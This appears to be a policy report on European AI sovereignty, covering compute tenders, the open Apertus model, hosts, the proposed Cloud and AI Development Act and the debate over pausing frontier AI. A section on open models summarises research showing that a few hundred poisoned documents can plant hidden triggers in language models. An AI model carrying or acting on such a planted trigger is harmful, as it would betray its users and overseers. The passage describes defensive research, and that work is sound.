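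The tender's sovereignty rules require each site to be led by a European-controlled company or public body and to keep data in the EU, beyond the reach of foreign courts. American and Asian companies that meet the conditions can join a consortium or buy computing time, according to Creatives Unite's *EU opens bidding for up to seven AI Gigafactories*. Bidders do not have to switch to European processors later, and the Commission has signed letters of intent with the American chip companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm. An American export order like those against China would not switch off chips already in place, but it could stop a site from adding or replacing chips.

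These sovereignty rules concern who controls the machines and the data, rather than what customers train on the machines. On safety, the specifications describe each site as a facility for "secure and trustworthy AI". Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories* adds that the technologies developed there should meet EU standards on safety and ethics. These aims are broad, and their requirements for customers will depend on the contracts EuroHPC JU signs with the winning bidders.

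Safety conditions would be useful because the AI Act places its duties on a model's provider, not on the computer's owner. EuroHPC JU and 18 member states will jointly buy part of the computing time, so they could attach conditions to it. For example, they could require anyone planning a training run above 10²⁵ FLOP to show the AI Office a safety framework before starting. The operator could also report how much computing power each customer used. That would give the AI Office the independent check on compute that The Future Society and two other groups asked for in November, at least for models trained on these machines.

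### What outsiders can learn from a fully open model

Full openness helps most when someone wants to know why a model behaves as it does. The Apertus team could explain why the model recited Shakespeare because they knew which passages they had planted in the training data and could search it for other copies. A researcher with only the weights could have found the recitation but would have had to guess its cause.

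Safety researchers mainly use open data and code to repeat a training run with one change. In 2024, researchers used the Allen Institute's published code and data to train models on text they had deliberately contaminated. With 0.1% of the data contaminated, three of the four attacks they tested survived later safety training. In 2025, a team from Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute trained models of up to 13 billion parameters and found that about 250 malicious documents could plant a hidden trigger at every size they tested. In some experiments, they continued training from checkpoints of Pythia, a fully open family of models from EleutherAI.

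The Apertus team planted a small set of contaminated examples in its own training data so that people could study the same problem in a larger model. AI Singapore chose to build a version of SEA-LION, its model for Southeast Asia, on Apertus partly because Apertus is fully open. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Swissinfo that researchers sometimes need to know exactly what data went into a model.

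Much of the published inspection of Apertus has come from people connected with the project, including separate papers on searching its training data and on tracing the model's answers back to that data. This work is useful, but it is not independent oversight. Ordinary users found one of the first version's worst faults just by talking to it. It tended to break down in long conversations, especially when the language changed. Openness makes independent inspection possible, but someone still needs the time, money and computing power to do it.

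Critics can fairly object that Apertus is too weak to show how frontier models fail. Researchers cannot use it to study how an AI agent breaks out of a test and into another company's systems, because it struggles with much simpler multi-step tasks. The AI Office's hardest questions to OpenAI and Anthropic concern abilities that none of the publicly funded models released so far probably has.

The objection is weaker for research on how training shapes a model. Planting a trigger took about the same number of malicious documents in larger models as in smaller ones, so a developer of a much larger model has reason to worry about small amounts of bad data. The EleutherAI and AISI experiments on filtering out biological knowledge also used fairly small models, but tested a safeguard that any developer could adopt. Someone still has to check whether both results hold for frontier models.

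The AI Office cannot assume that a tool developed on Apertus will work on Mythos 5, because a tool can fail even between two small models. One probe, a simple program that reads a model's internal activity to detect when it is making something up, worked on Llama 3.1 8B but at first failed on the Apertus model of the same size. The internal signals in Apertus grew about a hundredfold towards its later layers. After corrections, the probe ranked a made-up answer above a sound one about 90% of the time.

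Apertus could be more useful to the AI Office for practice. The office's inspectors could try to work out from the weights alone what data the model had learned from, or whether its developer had removed something, and then check their answers against the published record. This would help them judge how far to trust their methods before using them on a company that might dispute the findings. A closed developer could not easily offer the same practice without revealing its secrets.

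### If a public model reached the frontier

The builders of a public frontier model would have to give up much of the openness that makes Apertus valuable. Publishing the new model's weights would spread any dangerous capability it had, and publishing its data and code would show other developers how to reproduce that capability. Before training began, the builders would therefore need to agree on a rule for what to publish. Projects like OpenEuroLLM, which promise full openness from the start, would need an exception to that promise. Vetted researchers could still study the data and checkpoints on secure machines, as in the tiered system that Özcan and colleagues propose.

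A public body could delay a release more easily than Mistral, since it does not depend on sales. But its reputation would rest on openness, and the politicians who funded the model would want visible results. The model's developers should therefore not make the final decision on its release. The Apertus team currently runs its own blocking review, which is reasonable for a model of its capability. For a frontier model, an outside body such as a national safety institute should be able to block the release. The AI Office would be a poor choice if the EU had also paid for the computers, because that would deepen the office's existing conflict of interest.

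Security would have to change too. Universities can train models on a shared supercomputer with contributors from many institutions because nobody needs to steal weights that the developer plans to publish. A frontier project would need isolated machines, checks on staff and tight limits on who could copy the weights. Many academics would find such limits hard to accept. The project would also need specialists in biological weapons and hacking, and people on call to respond if the model caused harm.

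Some of the legal duties could apply long before a public model reached the frontier. By the simple compute formula, the 70B Apertus model would cross the AI Act's threshold after training on about seven trillion more tokens. Version 2.0, due in 2027, could therefore count as a systemic-risk model while still years behind the best models. The universities would then lose the exemption for open-source models and need a safety framework. They could also be fined up to €15 million, more than the estimated value of the computing time for the first large model. The act would let them argue that their model was an exception, and the published training data would help the AI Office check that claim.

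## Who hosts the models: sovereign clouds, public bodies and cooperatives

Most people cannot use a model like Apertus until somebody runs it for them. National supercomputing centres are set up for research jobs, not for answering the public's questions day and night, according to Public AI's *About the Inference Utility* (2025). Another organisation therefore has to host the model. Once a developer has published the weights, only the host can filter the model's answers, notice misuse or install a corrected version.

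### One request, four hosts

Suppose a security officer at a Dutch university finds a flaw in the university's software and asks a model to write a program that exploits it, to prove the flaw is real. Someone planning a break-in could send the same request.

If the university buys Claude through Amazon, the request may go to a data centre in Frankfurt, but two American companies control the service. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* binds the customer to Anthropic's usage policy and its list of supported countries. Anthropic's safeguards may block the request, and Anthropic can change them for every customer at once. The US government can order either company to stop serving foreigners, as it ordered Anthropic in June.

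A European sovereign cloud would more likely run an open-weight model such as Mistral Large 4. The host chooses the filters and keeps the logs. It can close a university's account, but it may not know which employee sent a given request. When Mistral publishes a safer version, the host has to install it itself. The US government cannot directly order a purely European host to stop, though it may have leverage over one that has an American subsidiary or depends on American software.

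A university that belongs to a cooperative is both a customer and a part-owner of the host. If staff and students use their university accounts, the university can identify who sent a suspicious request and call them. A student who misuses the model can face a disciplinary hearing, whereas someone Anthropic bans can try again with another email address. But a cooperative sees only its own members' traffic. Anthropic can compare an odd request with those of millions of other users, which makes organised campaigns easier to spot.

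The university could also run the model on its own servers. No supplier could then end the service or read the logs, but the university would have to provide every safeguard itself. This is reasonable for a university with a competent security team, though a criminal gang can also host the model and will leave the safeguards out.

| | US cloud (Claude through Amazon) | European sovereign cloud | Cooperative or public host | Own servers |
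|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can order a shutdown | US government, Amazon, Anthropic; the Commission within the EU | The host and European authorities; Washington indirectly | The host, its governing members and European authorities | The organisation and its national authorities |
| Who can see the logs | The customer; the companies, within their data terms; investigators | The host, the customer and European investigators | The host, the member institution and European investigators | The organisation and investigators with a court order |
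| Who applies filters | Anthropic; the customer can add more | The host or the customer | The host, under rules that members can influence | The organisation, if anyone |
| Who bans abusers | Anthropic or Amazon | The host bans customers; customers bar their own staff | The host or the member institution | The organisation bars its own staff |
| Who installs a safer version | Anthropic, for everyone | The host | The host | The organisation's technicians |
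| Who answers to users | The companies, under contract; Anthropic also answers to the AI Office | The host, under contract | The host answers to members, and they answer to their users | The organisation |

The entries for the three European hosts apply to open-weight models. If a European host only forwards requests to Claude, Anthropic and the US government keep the powers they have in the Amazon case.

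Hosts matter most for large models, which few people can run at home. At one byte per parameter, Large 4's trillion parameters take up a terabyte, which requires the memory of 13 Nvidia H100 processors. Many people who wanted to misuse the model would therefore have to use a host or rent machines. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) distinguishes clouds that sell finished applications from those that sell infrastructure, on which customers install their own software. An infrastructure company would not normally see what its customers ask their models, so it has little chance of noticing misuse.

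With more hosts, a fix is also more likely to reach some of them late. If each of 50 hosts had a 95% chance of installing a safer version within a week, and the chances were independent, the chance that all 50 would do so is only about 8%. A delay would matter less at a university service limited to staff and students than at a service open to anyone with an email address.

### CADA's four levels

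On 3 June 2026 the Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA), which would grade the hosts used by Europe's public bodies. It would also speed up permits for data centres, with the aim of tripling the EU's capacity within five to seven years. The same package included a second Chips Act, a strategy for open-source software and a plan for AI in the energy sector. The US government issued its order against Anthropic nine days later, and Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* argues that the order did more for the sovereignty agenda than any policy paper could have.

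The law would apply to AI as well as to storage and computing. WSGR Data Advisor's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud* (2026) points out that the law's definition of a cloud service includes AI systems that run remotely. A ministry that paid for access to Claude would therefore be buying a cloud service, which would need the right grade.

The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) set out the criteria for four "Union assurance levels".

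| Level | Who checks | Control from outside the EU | Staff | Other main criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company assesses itself | Allowed | No general rule on location | Company established in the EU; machines and data in the EU unless the customer asks otherwise |
| 2 | An independent auditor, with a yearly review | Allowed if the company can prevent foreign access, interruption and sanctions | In the EU | Cybersecurity certificate; list of software components; plan for replacing foreign software |
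| 3 | As level 2 | Barred, unless the Commission has approved the country | EU citizens in the EU | Much as level 2 |
| 4 | As level 2 | Barred | EU citizens in the EU | Highest cybersecurity certificate; no foreign control over how the software develops |

At level 1, a foreign-owned company must also guarantee that no law or practice in its home country requires it to report software flaws to its government before attackers are known to have exploited them. China has had such a reporting rule since 2021, so this criterion is probably aimed at Chinese cloud providers.

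In *EU Tech Sovereignty Package*, a brief for Harvard's Belfer Center, Blancato (2026) expects the big American cloud providers to qualify for level 1. They could reach level 2 through joint ventures majority-owned by a European company. One such venture is S3NS, which the French defence company Thales runs with Google Cloud. In April 2026, four providers won a Commission cloud contract. One of the four relied on S3NS, and the service it offered scored lower on sovereignty than the other three.

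Level 2 is the first level to directly address a cutoff like the one in June. It requires a foreign-owned host to show that its home government cannot interrupt the service or make it enforce an embargo. Anthropic could not have shown this on 12 June, so a service it ran itself would probably fail Level 2. It could give its weights to a European-owned operator, but the US government could forbid that as an export. Level 1 has no comparable criterion, so a public body that bought Claude at that level could lose access overnight.

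Level 3 allows an exception for companies from countries the Commission has approved. An approved country must protect personal data adequately and keep its own cloud market open to Europeans. It must also have no measures that could force a company to disrupt its service or that impede the supply of state-of-the-art technology. The American order did both, so on a straightforward reading of its own text, the Commission could hardly approve the United States.

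### Whom the law would bind

The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) would require public bodies and EU institutions to use services of at least level 1. Within a year of the law entering into force, each government would have to identify the public activities that help preserve "public order" in essential sectors such as energy and health, or in areas such as defence, policing and justice. It would then choose level 2, 3 or 4 for each activity. The Commission could overrule a choice it considered too weak, and a body on an unsuitable cloud would have up to 12 months to move.

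*The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, which Irion (2026) wrote with Zuzanna Warso of the think tank Open Future, estimates that about 70% of public activities would remain at level 1, the lowest level. Blancato puts about 1% of public-sector data at level 4, the highest. Because the first figure is for activities and the second is for data, they don't show how much would fall in between. But they suggest that the strictest rules would cover very little, and that most public bodies would get no protection against a foreign shutdown.

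A public body may still buy an ungraded service if no adequate alternative exists, if a similar tender in the past year attracted no suitable bids, or if compliance would cost disproportionately more. Private companies can assess their own needs voluntarily, though in particular circumstances the Commission could impose requirements on those in critical sectors. The Parliament's draft report would apparently go further. Telecompaper's *Connect Europe urges caution over EU CADA plans to apply sovereignty requirements* reports that the telecoms association Connect Europe opposes hastily extending mandatory rules to private operators of critical services.

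CADA is still a proposal, and the Parliament and the Council must agree on a text before it becomes law. Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) shows that members of the Parliament were still arguing for it in November. Before publishing the proposal, the Commission was aiming for adoption in the last quarter of 2027. If CADA is adopted then and its deadlines stay the same, governments would finish their first assessments in late 2028, and some ministries could stay on unsuitable clouds until late 2029.

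Enforcement would fall mainly to the country where a cloud company has its head office. Blancato worries that American companies will look for lenient governments. The proposal partly guards against this, because other countries would have 60 days to object to a grade and could ask the Commission to settle the dispute. Irion and Warso also worry that a foreign government could pressure the Commission in settling disputes. They would prefer an independent board of national authorities, which would at least make it harder to trade a cloud company's grade for relief from tariffs.

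### Criteria that leave out the model

CADA's criteria cover who owns a host, which laws apply to it, where its staff and machines are, and who controls its software. They do not cover the safety of the AI model it runs, so they don't require a host to test what the model can do, watch for misuse or install a safer version by a deadline. A level 3 service could offer a model that never refuses a request, as long as the service met the rules on ownership, staff, data and cybersecurity.

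The Commission says the AI Act and CADA complement each other because the AI Act covers safety but not sovereignty. This is true for developers, but it leaves a gap for hosts that run somebody else's unmodified model. The AI Act does not treat such a host as the model's provider, and CADA grades it only on sovereignty. Under CADA, a customer could claim compensation if the host broke its sovereignty obligations, but someone harmed because the host ignored obvious misuse could not.

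The criterion closest to a check on the model requires hosts to block remote features in open-source software that someone could use to tamper with a system. A trigger planted in a model's training data might allow similar tampering, since an attacker could activate it by sending the right words. But CADA uses another EU law's definition of software as computer code, and a file of weights is not obviously code.

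The definition matters even more at level 4, where no foreign company may control how the software develops. If weights count as software, a level 4 host might be unable to use DeepSeek's models, although it could argue that nobody in China controls a copy it has downloaded and maintains itself. If weights do not count, the host could install the models without any check under this criterion. Lawmakers should specify whether weights count as software.

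CADA's data rules could also make misuse harder to detect. From level 2 upwards, data generated by using a service may not leave the EU, so Anthropic's investigators in San Francisco could not read the Dutch officer's request even if Claude were available at that level. Under the annexes, auditors also look for contracts that limit data processing to delivering the service and exclude model improvements or "any other secondary purpose". Detecting misuse is presumably part of running a secure service, but a host that trained a better misuse filter on its own logs might be breaking its contract. The law should explicitly allow such training.

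The same gap appears where CADA promotes frontier AI. It would give public computing time to priority projects that involve at least three member states and pool their resources. The selection criteria require a project to be pioneering but do not require a safety plan.

The assurance criteria could require hosts of AI models to name a contact for abuse reports, keep security logs for a fixed period and install urgent model fixes within days. None of this needs a separate law. The Commission would have to review the criteria at least every 18 months, but its power to amend them is meant for sovereignty, so the safest course would be for the Parliament to add these conditions before the law passes. Public buyers could also put them in their contracts now.

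### Would the rules keep Europeans from better models?

The International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), an American research centre that takes money from companies on both sides of such debates, made the main economic case against strict sovereignty rules two weeks before the Commission published its proposal. Its paper, *Build AI, Don't Block Access* (Barczentewicz, 2026), argues that excluding foreign providers by nationality would hurt European users more than it would hurt the providers.

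Barczentewicz calls a ban "self-rationing with better branding" because Europe is short of good computing capacity. Only three EU-based companies appeared in the top three tiers of a ranking of rentable AI clusters by the consultancy SemiAnalysis, and only one of them was among the four winners of the Commission's April contract. He argues that Europe could not quickly build more capacity, because advanced chips, memory and packaging would stay scarce until at least 2027 and large buyers had already reserved much of the supply. A ban would therefore leave Europeans with slower research and weaker models while their competitors kept the best ones.

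He limits the argument to training frontier models, running them at scale and buying access to the best closed ones. He accepts that using European machines may cost little for companies that adapt smaller open-weight models.

The proposal that followed is much milder than the rule he feared. American clouds can qualify for level 1, most private companies face no restriction, and a public body can go outside the system when it has no adequate alternative. Irion and Warso make the opposite complaint, that the law would probably preserve the status quo. They want higher levels to be available for more public work, and they want it to be normal to use several suppliers.

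The June order also weakened Barczentewicz's argument. He treated European rules as the threat to European access, but less than four weeks later the American government itself withdrew access. A hospital that gains more from a frontier model loses more when the model disappears, so the value of access is also a reason to have a fallback.

His objection is strongest for cybersecurity. The police forces, power companies and defence ministries that might need level 3 or 4 are also among those with most to gain from a model that finds security flaws before attackers do. The best such models are American and closed. CADA's exception would probably let a public body buy one for defence, but only "on an exceptional basis" and with a justification, which it may not have time to write during an attack. Governments could approve a few defensive uses in advance, on separate systems that hold no sensitive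 data, and keep an open-weight model ready in case they lose access to the American ones.

Barczentewicz also warns that European ownership does not guarantee immunity from foreign law. The French cloud company OVHcloud received a Canadian production order for data it held in Europe. From level 2 upwards, CADA would require a European company to separate itself legally and technically from its foreign subsidiaries. That should help, though a foreign court could still threaten a subsidiary's staff or assets.

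### SURF and govdigital

SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch universities and research institutions, has existed since 1971. Its 121 members in 2024 included universities of applied sciences. SURF buys digital services jointly for its members and runs some of its own.

SURF's AI hub is meant to give universities an alternative to separate contracts with American companies. SURF's slides describe open-source models for text, sound and images, all running on local machines. The slides also allow for models trained at the universities of Rotterdam, Leiden and Groningen, and perhaps for GPT-NL. Computer Weekly's *Dutch Surf tests practical route out of Big Tech dependency* reports that SURF manages the requirements for quality, privacy and legal jurisdiction centrally. That spares each university from negotiating them alone.

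The hub could also connect users to closed models. *AI Hub* (Vromans, 2025), a presentation for SURF, describes it as a trusted link through which users choose among models, from those of large American companies to one built by SURF or a European non-profit group. A single login could then give access to services with very different risks. If the US government cut off an American model, SURF could switch its members to one on its own machines, provided it had enough capacity. SURF could also apply its own filters to both models, but only the American developer could fix the closed one.

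Member control should help a host set filters that suit its users. SURF is already testing its own video platform, partly because YouTube's moderation can catch Dutch teaching videos about drugs or breast cancer research. A language model that refuses every question about drugs would cause the same problem for a medical faculty. A cooperative could loosen the filter for that faculty only, though it would need someone qualified to judge which requests were dangerous. Students may be the heaviest users, but they are not members of SURF and depend on their universities to represent them.

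Germany's govdigital is a cooperative of public IT companies that serve federal, state and local government. It runs the portal of the German Administration Cloud, where those companies can offer services to other public bodies. If one of them offered a language model there, govdigital would control the catalogue, the IT company would run the machines, and a town hall using the model would manage its user accounts. Each could stop part of the service, so they would need to agree in advance on who investigates abuse and who can suspend the model in an emergency. The IT companies hold the votes in the cooperative, so the town's residents could influence decisions about the model only indirectly.

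CADA would extend this kind of sharing across Europe through a voluntary EuroCloud Federation. Public bodies could offer one another computing services at cost and without a tender, provided they owned the hardware directly or through an organisation they controlled. They would have to run the services securely and reliably, but the proposal sets no rules on the misuse of AI models they share.

The University of Tartu in Estonia, a public host that is not a cooperative, sells access to language models from its computing centre, UT HPC. UT HPC's *LLM Inference API Terms of Use* describes an interface compatible with OpenAI's, and Public AI uses the same format. Customers can therefore move their software from one such host to another fairly easily, which makes it practical to have a fallback. A user banned for abuse can move just as easily, and other hosts don't learn of the ban unless the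 host that imposed it tells them.

### An American host for a Swiss model

Public AI, one of the signatories of Mozilla's open letter, runs Apertus and SEA-LION v4, a Southeast Asian model, for any adult who opens an account. The service opened in September 2025, and in its first week Public AI reported more than 15,000 users and six computing partners in five countries. Donated computing time and advertising support free access, and Public AI hopes that states and institutions will eventually provide stable funding.

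Public AI's service is less European than its Swiss model, Apertus, suggests. Its *Terms and Privacy* names Metagov, an American non-profit, as the operator and applies Massachusetts law to disputes. The computing partners include Amazon as well as the Swiss supercomputing centre. Public AI has no EU representative, offers no formal data-processing agreements and does not promise to store data outside the United States. It advises organisations that need such guarantees to go elsewhere. An American order could therefore cut off access to Apertus through Public AI, although anyone could still download the model and run it in Europe.

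Public AI's terms ban fraud, malware, attempts to defeat a model's safeguards, and decisions about credit, jobs or medical care made without proper human review. The Dutch security officer's exploit might break the malware rule, because the terms contain no stated exception for defensive work. Public AI keeps technical logs for up to 90 days. It can close an account for any reason, and the "Enforcement and Appeals" section does not explain how to appeal.

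Users of Public AI also have no vote, and no formal power to change its abuse policy or remove its managers. They can see how the project works, since it describes its funding, choice of models and operating principles as fully open. It also invites communities to decide on national system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. Its liability to a user is normally limited to $100 or the fees paid over the previous year, whichever is greater.

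The privacy terms also conflict. In one passage, Public AI promises not to share account information without explicit permission, but in another it allows vetted academics to receive raw copies of the database, including usernames, email addresses and conversations, unless a user opts out. These records could be very useful for research on how people misuse AI, but Public AI should ask users first or remove the names. The project warns people not to enter sensitive data and admits that it has had no formal security audit. Those limits are reasonable for a small research service, but not for a host that a ministry would rely on.

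### How independent Mistral can be

Mistral comes closer than these hosts to controlling the whole chain, because it builds models and trained Large 4 in its own data centres. In June 2025 Mistral and Nvidia announced a cloud service starting with 18,000 of Nvidia's newest processors in France, and in February 2026 Mistral said it would invest €1.2 billion in data centres in Sweden. With its own machines, Mistral can serve European customers even if an American cloud company withdraws. It can also watch for misuse and update the model at once for everyone who uses its service.

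Microsoft is a useful partner for Mistral and a possible weak point. Its 2024 investment was far too small to give it control of the company, but it sells access to Mistral models on its own cloud. Customers who use them there depend on an American host, so the US government could interrupt the service even though the developer is French. They could then move to Mistral's own service or, where the licence allows, run the weights elsewhere. That is a better position than Claude customers were in last June, but only if they have tested the alternative and have enough computing power for it.

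CADA's auditors would have to consider more than Microsoft's small stake in Mistral. They would check who can appoint directors or veto decisions, and whether commercial or financial links give an outsider influence over strategy. A contract that brought in much of Mistral's revenue might matter more than shares, as might the company's supply of chips, since Nvidia is also an investor.

Every European host that offers large models on Nvidia hardware depends on American chips. CADA excludes hardware from its criteria, probably because almost no AI service could qualify otherwise. Irion and Warso object that hardware and software dependencies are hard to separate. Nvidia's processors, for example, need drivers and other software that Nvidia develops. Read literally, the level 4 ban on foreign control over software could exclude an AI service that runs on these processors, even though the chips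 would be exempt. Lawmakers would then have to soften the rule or accept that hardly any powerful model could meet it.

The package's second Chips Act aims to give Europe a plant for advanced AI chips and to encourage European companies to buy them, at an estimated cost of €120 billion in public and private money. Blancato expects only a modest increase in manufacturing, because Europe's share has stayed at 8 to 10% since the 1990s. Until that changes, European hosts can protect themselves by keeping spare processors and making sure their models also run on other makers' chips. An American export ban would then leave them several years to find new suppliers, whereas Fable's users had a few hours' notice at most.

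## Whether more developers make slowing down harder

A European frontier developer would give Europeans access to a model that the US government could not cut off. But governments or developers who wanted to slow AI down would then need one more company to hold back. How much this matters depends on how close the company got to the frontier and whether anyone had the authority to order it to stop.

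### The race argument

The case against adding a developer has five premises:

1. At some point developers should slow down, because their models are improving faster than their methods for controlling them.
2. A slowdown works only if every developer near the frontier joins it.
3. Each developer is tempted to carry on while the others wait, since it could win their customers and researchers.
4. Developers cannot easily check whether their rivals have really stopped.
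5. A European developer would come near enough to the frontier to count, and would add to the existing developers instead of replacing one.

The president of the Commission now supports the premise that developers should slow down. In her State of the Union address in September 2026, von der Leyen said that the heads of the most advanced companies thought it was time to slow work on models that improve themselves, and that Europe should be equally clear. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) quotes Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute, who was unhappy to hear an American company's slogan "copied almost wholesale".

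Adding developers might make a pause less likely to hold. Suppose each developer that agrees to a pause keeps to it with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The chance that all of them keep to it is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, with four developers and 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, with five.

| Developers | Each keeps the pause with probability 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
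| 5 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| 7 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.70 |

The probabilities are invented, but the table shows that reliability can matter more than the number of developers. A pause is more likely to survive with five developers who each hold firm 95% of the time than with four who each hold firm 90% of the time. So a good way of catching cheats could more than offset the risk added by a fifth developer. If one of the original four had only an even chance of holding firm, the pause would survive with probability 0.36, so one unreliable member does more damage than one extra member.

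The least realistic assumption is that the developers decide independently. They hire from the same pool of researchers, read about the same accidents and answer to a few governments. If one law or scare decided what all of them did, they would all keep the pause or all break it, and the probability would stay at 0.9 whether there were four developers or five.

A pause can also be more fragile when developers' decisions depend on each other. A company that will wait only if its rivals wait has to guess whether all of them will. If each rival independently has a 0.9 probability of waiting, the probability that all of them wait is 0.73 with three rivals and 0.66 with four. If the extra doubt lowered each company's own probability from 0.9 to 0.88, a five-member pause would survive with probability 0.53 instead of 0.59. The fifth company could have this effect even if it were not dangerous,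 because an executive in San Francisco could cite it as a reason not to wait.

The premise about closeness to the frontier is the weakest one for Europe. If the leaders stop for a while and a trailing developer carries on at its old pace, then

gap after the pause = gap before the pause − length of the pause

If the leading developers paused for three months, a developer nine months behind that kept working would still be six months behind. It would probably gain less than three months, because trailing developers learn a lot from the leaders' new models and the leaders wouldn't be releasing any. European models are roughly six to twelve months behind, so their developers could undermine a year-long pause by catching up, but not a pause of a few weeks.

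### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage saying that Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights better against theft and to improve its alignment, or how reliably it does what its developers intend. No incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) notes that the announcement followed up a September essay in which Amodei had called for a slowdown.

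Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to do AI research, so that AI cannot speed up its own development too quickly. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. Two sets of forecasters have both used models from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to estimate what these measures would achieve.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities (Lifland) |
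| 14-day wait for each new model | About 4 weeks until AI can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland); 37 days until superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60-day wait for each new model | 126 days until superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks the figure of two to three days is slightly too low. The delay is so short because Anthropic's research continues during the six weeks and only the training run is late. Gould and Bostock (2026) argue similarly in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that researchers who may not use the newest model still have the previous one, which is nearly as good. All these numbers depend on contested guesses about how fast AI will automate research, but they are far below the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped pacing might gain.

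Chinese open models seem unlikely to fill the gap Anthropic has left, at least in hacking. By the British institute's July figures, the best of them were four to seven months behind, so gaining six weeks would still leave them at least two and a half months short. The gap varies by skill, and by October Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had beaten Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 on one test of command-line work. A contributor to the newsletter Silicon Continent, citing an American government evaluation from May, thinks the Chinese open models are falling further behind, but the British figures show them catching up. Europe's Mistral is even less likely to fill the gap, because its Large 4 model trails the best Chinese models on most tests.

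OpenAI and Google are much better placed, because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Amodei. One sign that they might not seize the chance is a section of *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) headed "OpenAI Also Wants to Pace".

Anthropic has not withdrawn any product, so its customers have no immediate reason to look elsewhere. European customers who do switch may not choose a European model. 虎嗅网's *造，还是投降？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, describes a Mistral customer that replaced Mistral's models with three Chinese ones, Qwen, GLM and Kimi, running on European servers, and halved the cost.

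Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so they could wait roughly that long at most without China's agreement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks the short lead is a reason to pause, because making AI safe will take many years of slower development. He argues that the United States should pause its research as soon as possible, show China that it is serious and negotiate a joint slowdown.

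On either view, the United States would be willing to slow down only until China caught up, and a European developer would shorten that time only by overtaking the Chinese ones. That would change if Washington and Beijing reached a deal to slow down. The strongest European developer might then be the closest competitor outside the deal, and it could become the main reason to doubt the agreement even if it had hardly mattered to the race before.

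### Getting into the room

Supporters of European AI can use this point in their favour. If a deal cannot hold without Europe, the Americans and Chinese have to invite Europe to negotiate it. At present Europe is left out. In his essay, Amodei welcomes the steps the White House took during a Chinese state visit in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. He asks democratic governments to work with industry on the pace of AI, but the international agreement he proposes is between the United States and China.

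Europe has played a modest part so far. In *State of the Union 2026* (2026), the European Commission promises a meeting with the main frontier developers to discuss how Europe can "support ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier". The word "support" suggests that industry would lead. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, told Soares and Jahangir that Brussels still hasn't set clear red lines or decided what it will do if nobody can show that a system is under control.

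The race argument and the argument for a seat both start from Europe's power to spoil an agreement, but they differ over what Europe would do with that power. The history of nuclear weapons gives some support to each. Britain had the bomb and helped negotiate the 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere. France had it too, but refused to sign and went on testing in the atmosphere until 1974. Having missiles did not get either country into the American–Soviet talks on limiting them in the 1970s. A European frontier model might therefore give Europe a seat in negotiations or an excuse to stay outside an agreement.

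Europe could gain a say in how frontier AI is governed, without adding another developer, by controlling something the existing developers need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. The Netherlands knows who is buying these machines, so its help would make an agreement to limit training compute easier to enforce. Shamir argues more broadly that because the chip supply chain runs through the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, Washington cannot restrict its allies' access to models for long while relying on their components.

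But a halt in ASML's sales would reduce the supply of chips only gradually, over years, because chip factories already own many of its machines. The machines also contain American parts, which gives the US government a say in who may buy them. The Dutch government has kept the most advanced ones out of China since 2019, largely at America's request, but this has not gained Europe a place in the AI talks. If the Dutch want something in return, they will have to ask for it before the next restriction.

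However, ASML has commercial reasons to oppose a slowdown. It sells more machines when developers build more data centres. According to *Europe Needs An AI Strategy*, a blog post by the software company Kilo, ASML also invested €1.3 billion in the AI developer Mistral and has a seat on its strategic committee.

### Build

Arthur Mensch argued for European frontier models in his essay "Build or surrender", published on 15 October. He wrote that Europe let others own the platforms of the internet, and that its companies now pay American cloud and software firms more than €260 billion a year. *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) quotes his later warning that a Europe which only builds applications will get "leftovers". Mensch does not think downloadable foreign models solve the problem. "Dependence on others, even on their openness, is still dependence,"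 he wrote (quoted in *Mistral-Chef*, Cornelißen, 2026). His reason is that whoever makes the models decides what comes next and under which licence.

Jarek Kutylowski, who runs the German translation company DeepL, agrees with him. On the day of Mensch's essay, 59 European founders, scientists and other leaders published The54's *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (2026), an open letter asking for investment, flagship institutions and a strategy to win. They are in a hurry because the EU is now negotiating its budget for 2028 to 2034. Germany's innovation agency, SPRIND, invites founders to imagine starting a frontier lab with €1 billion and "full permission to build".

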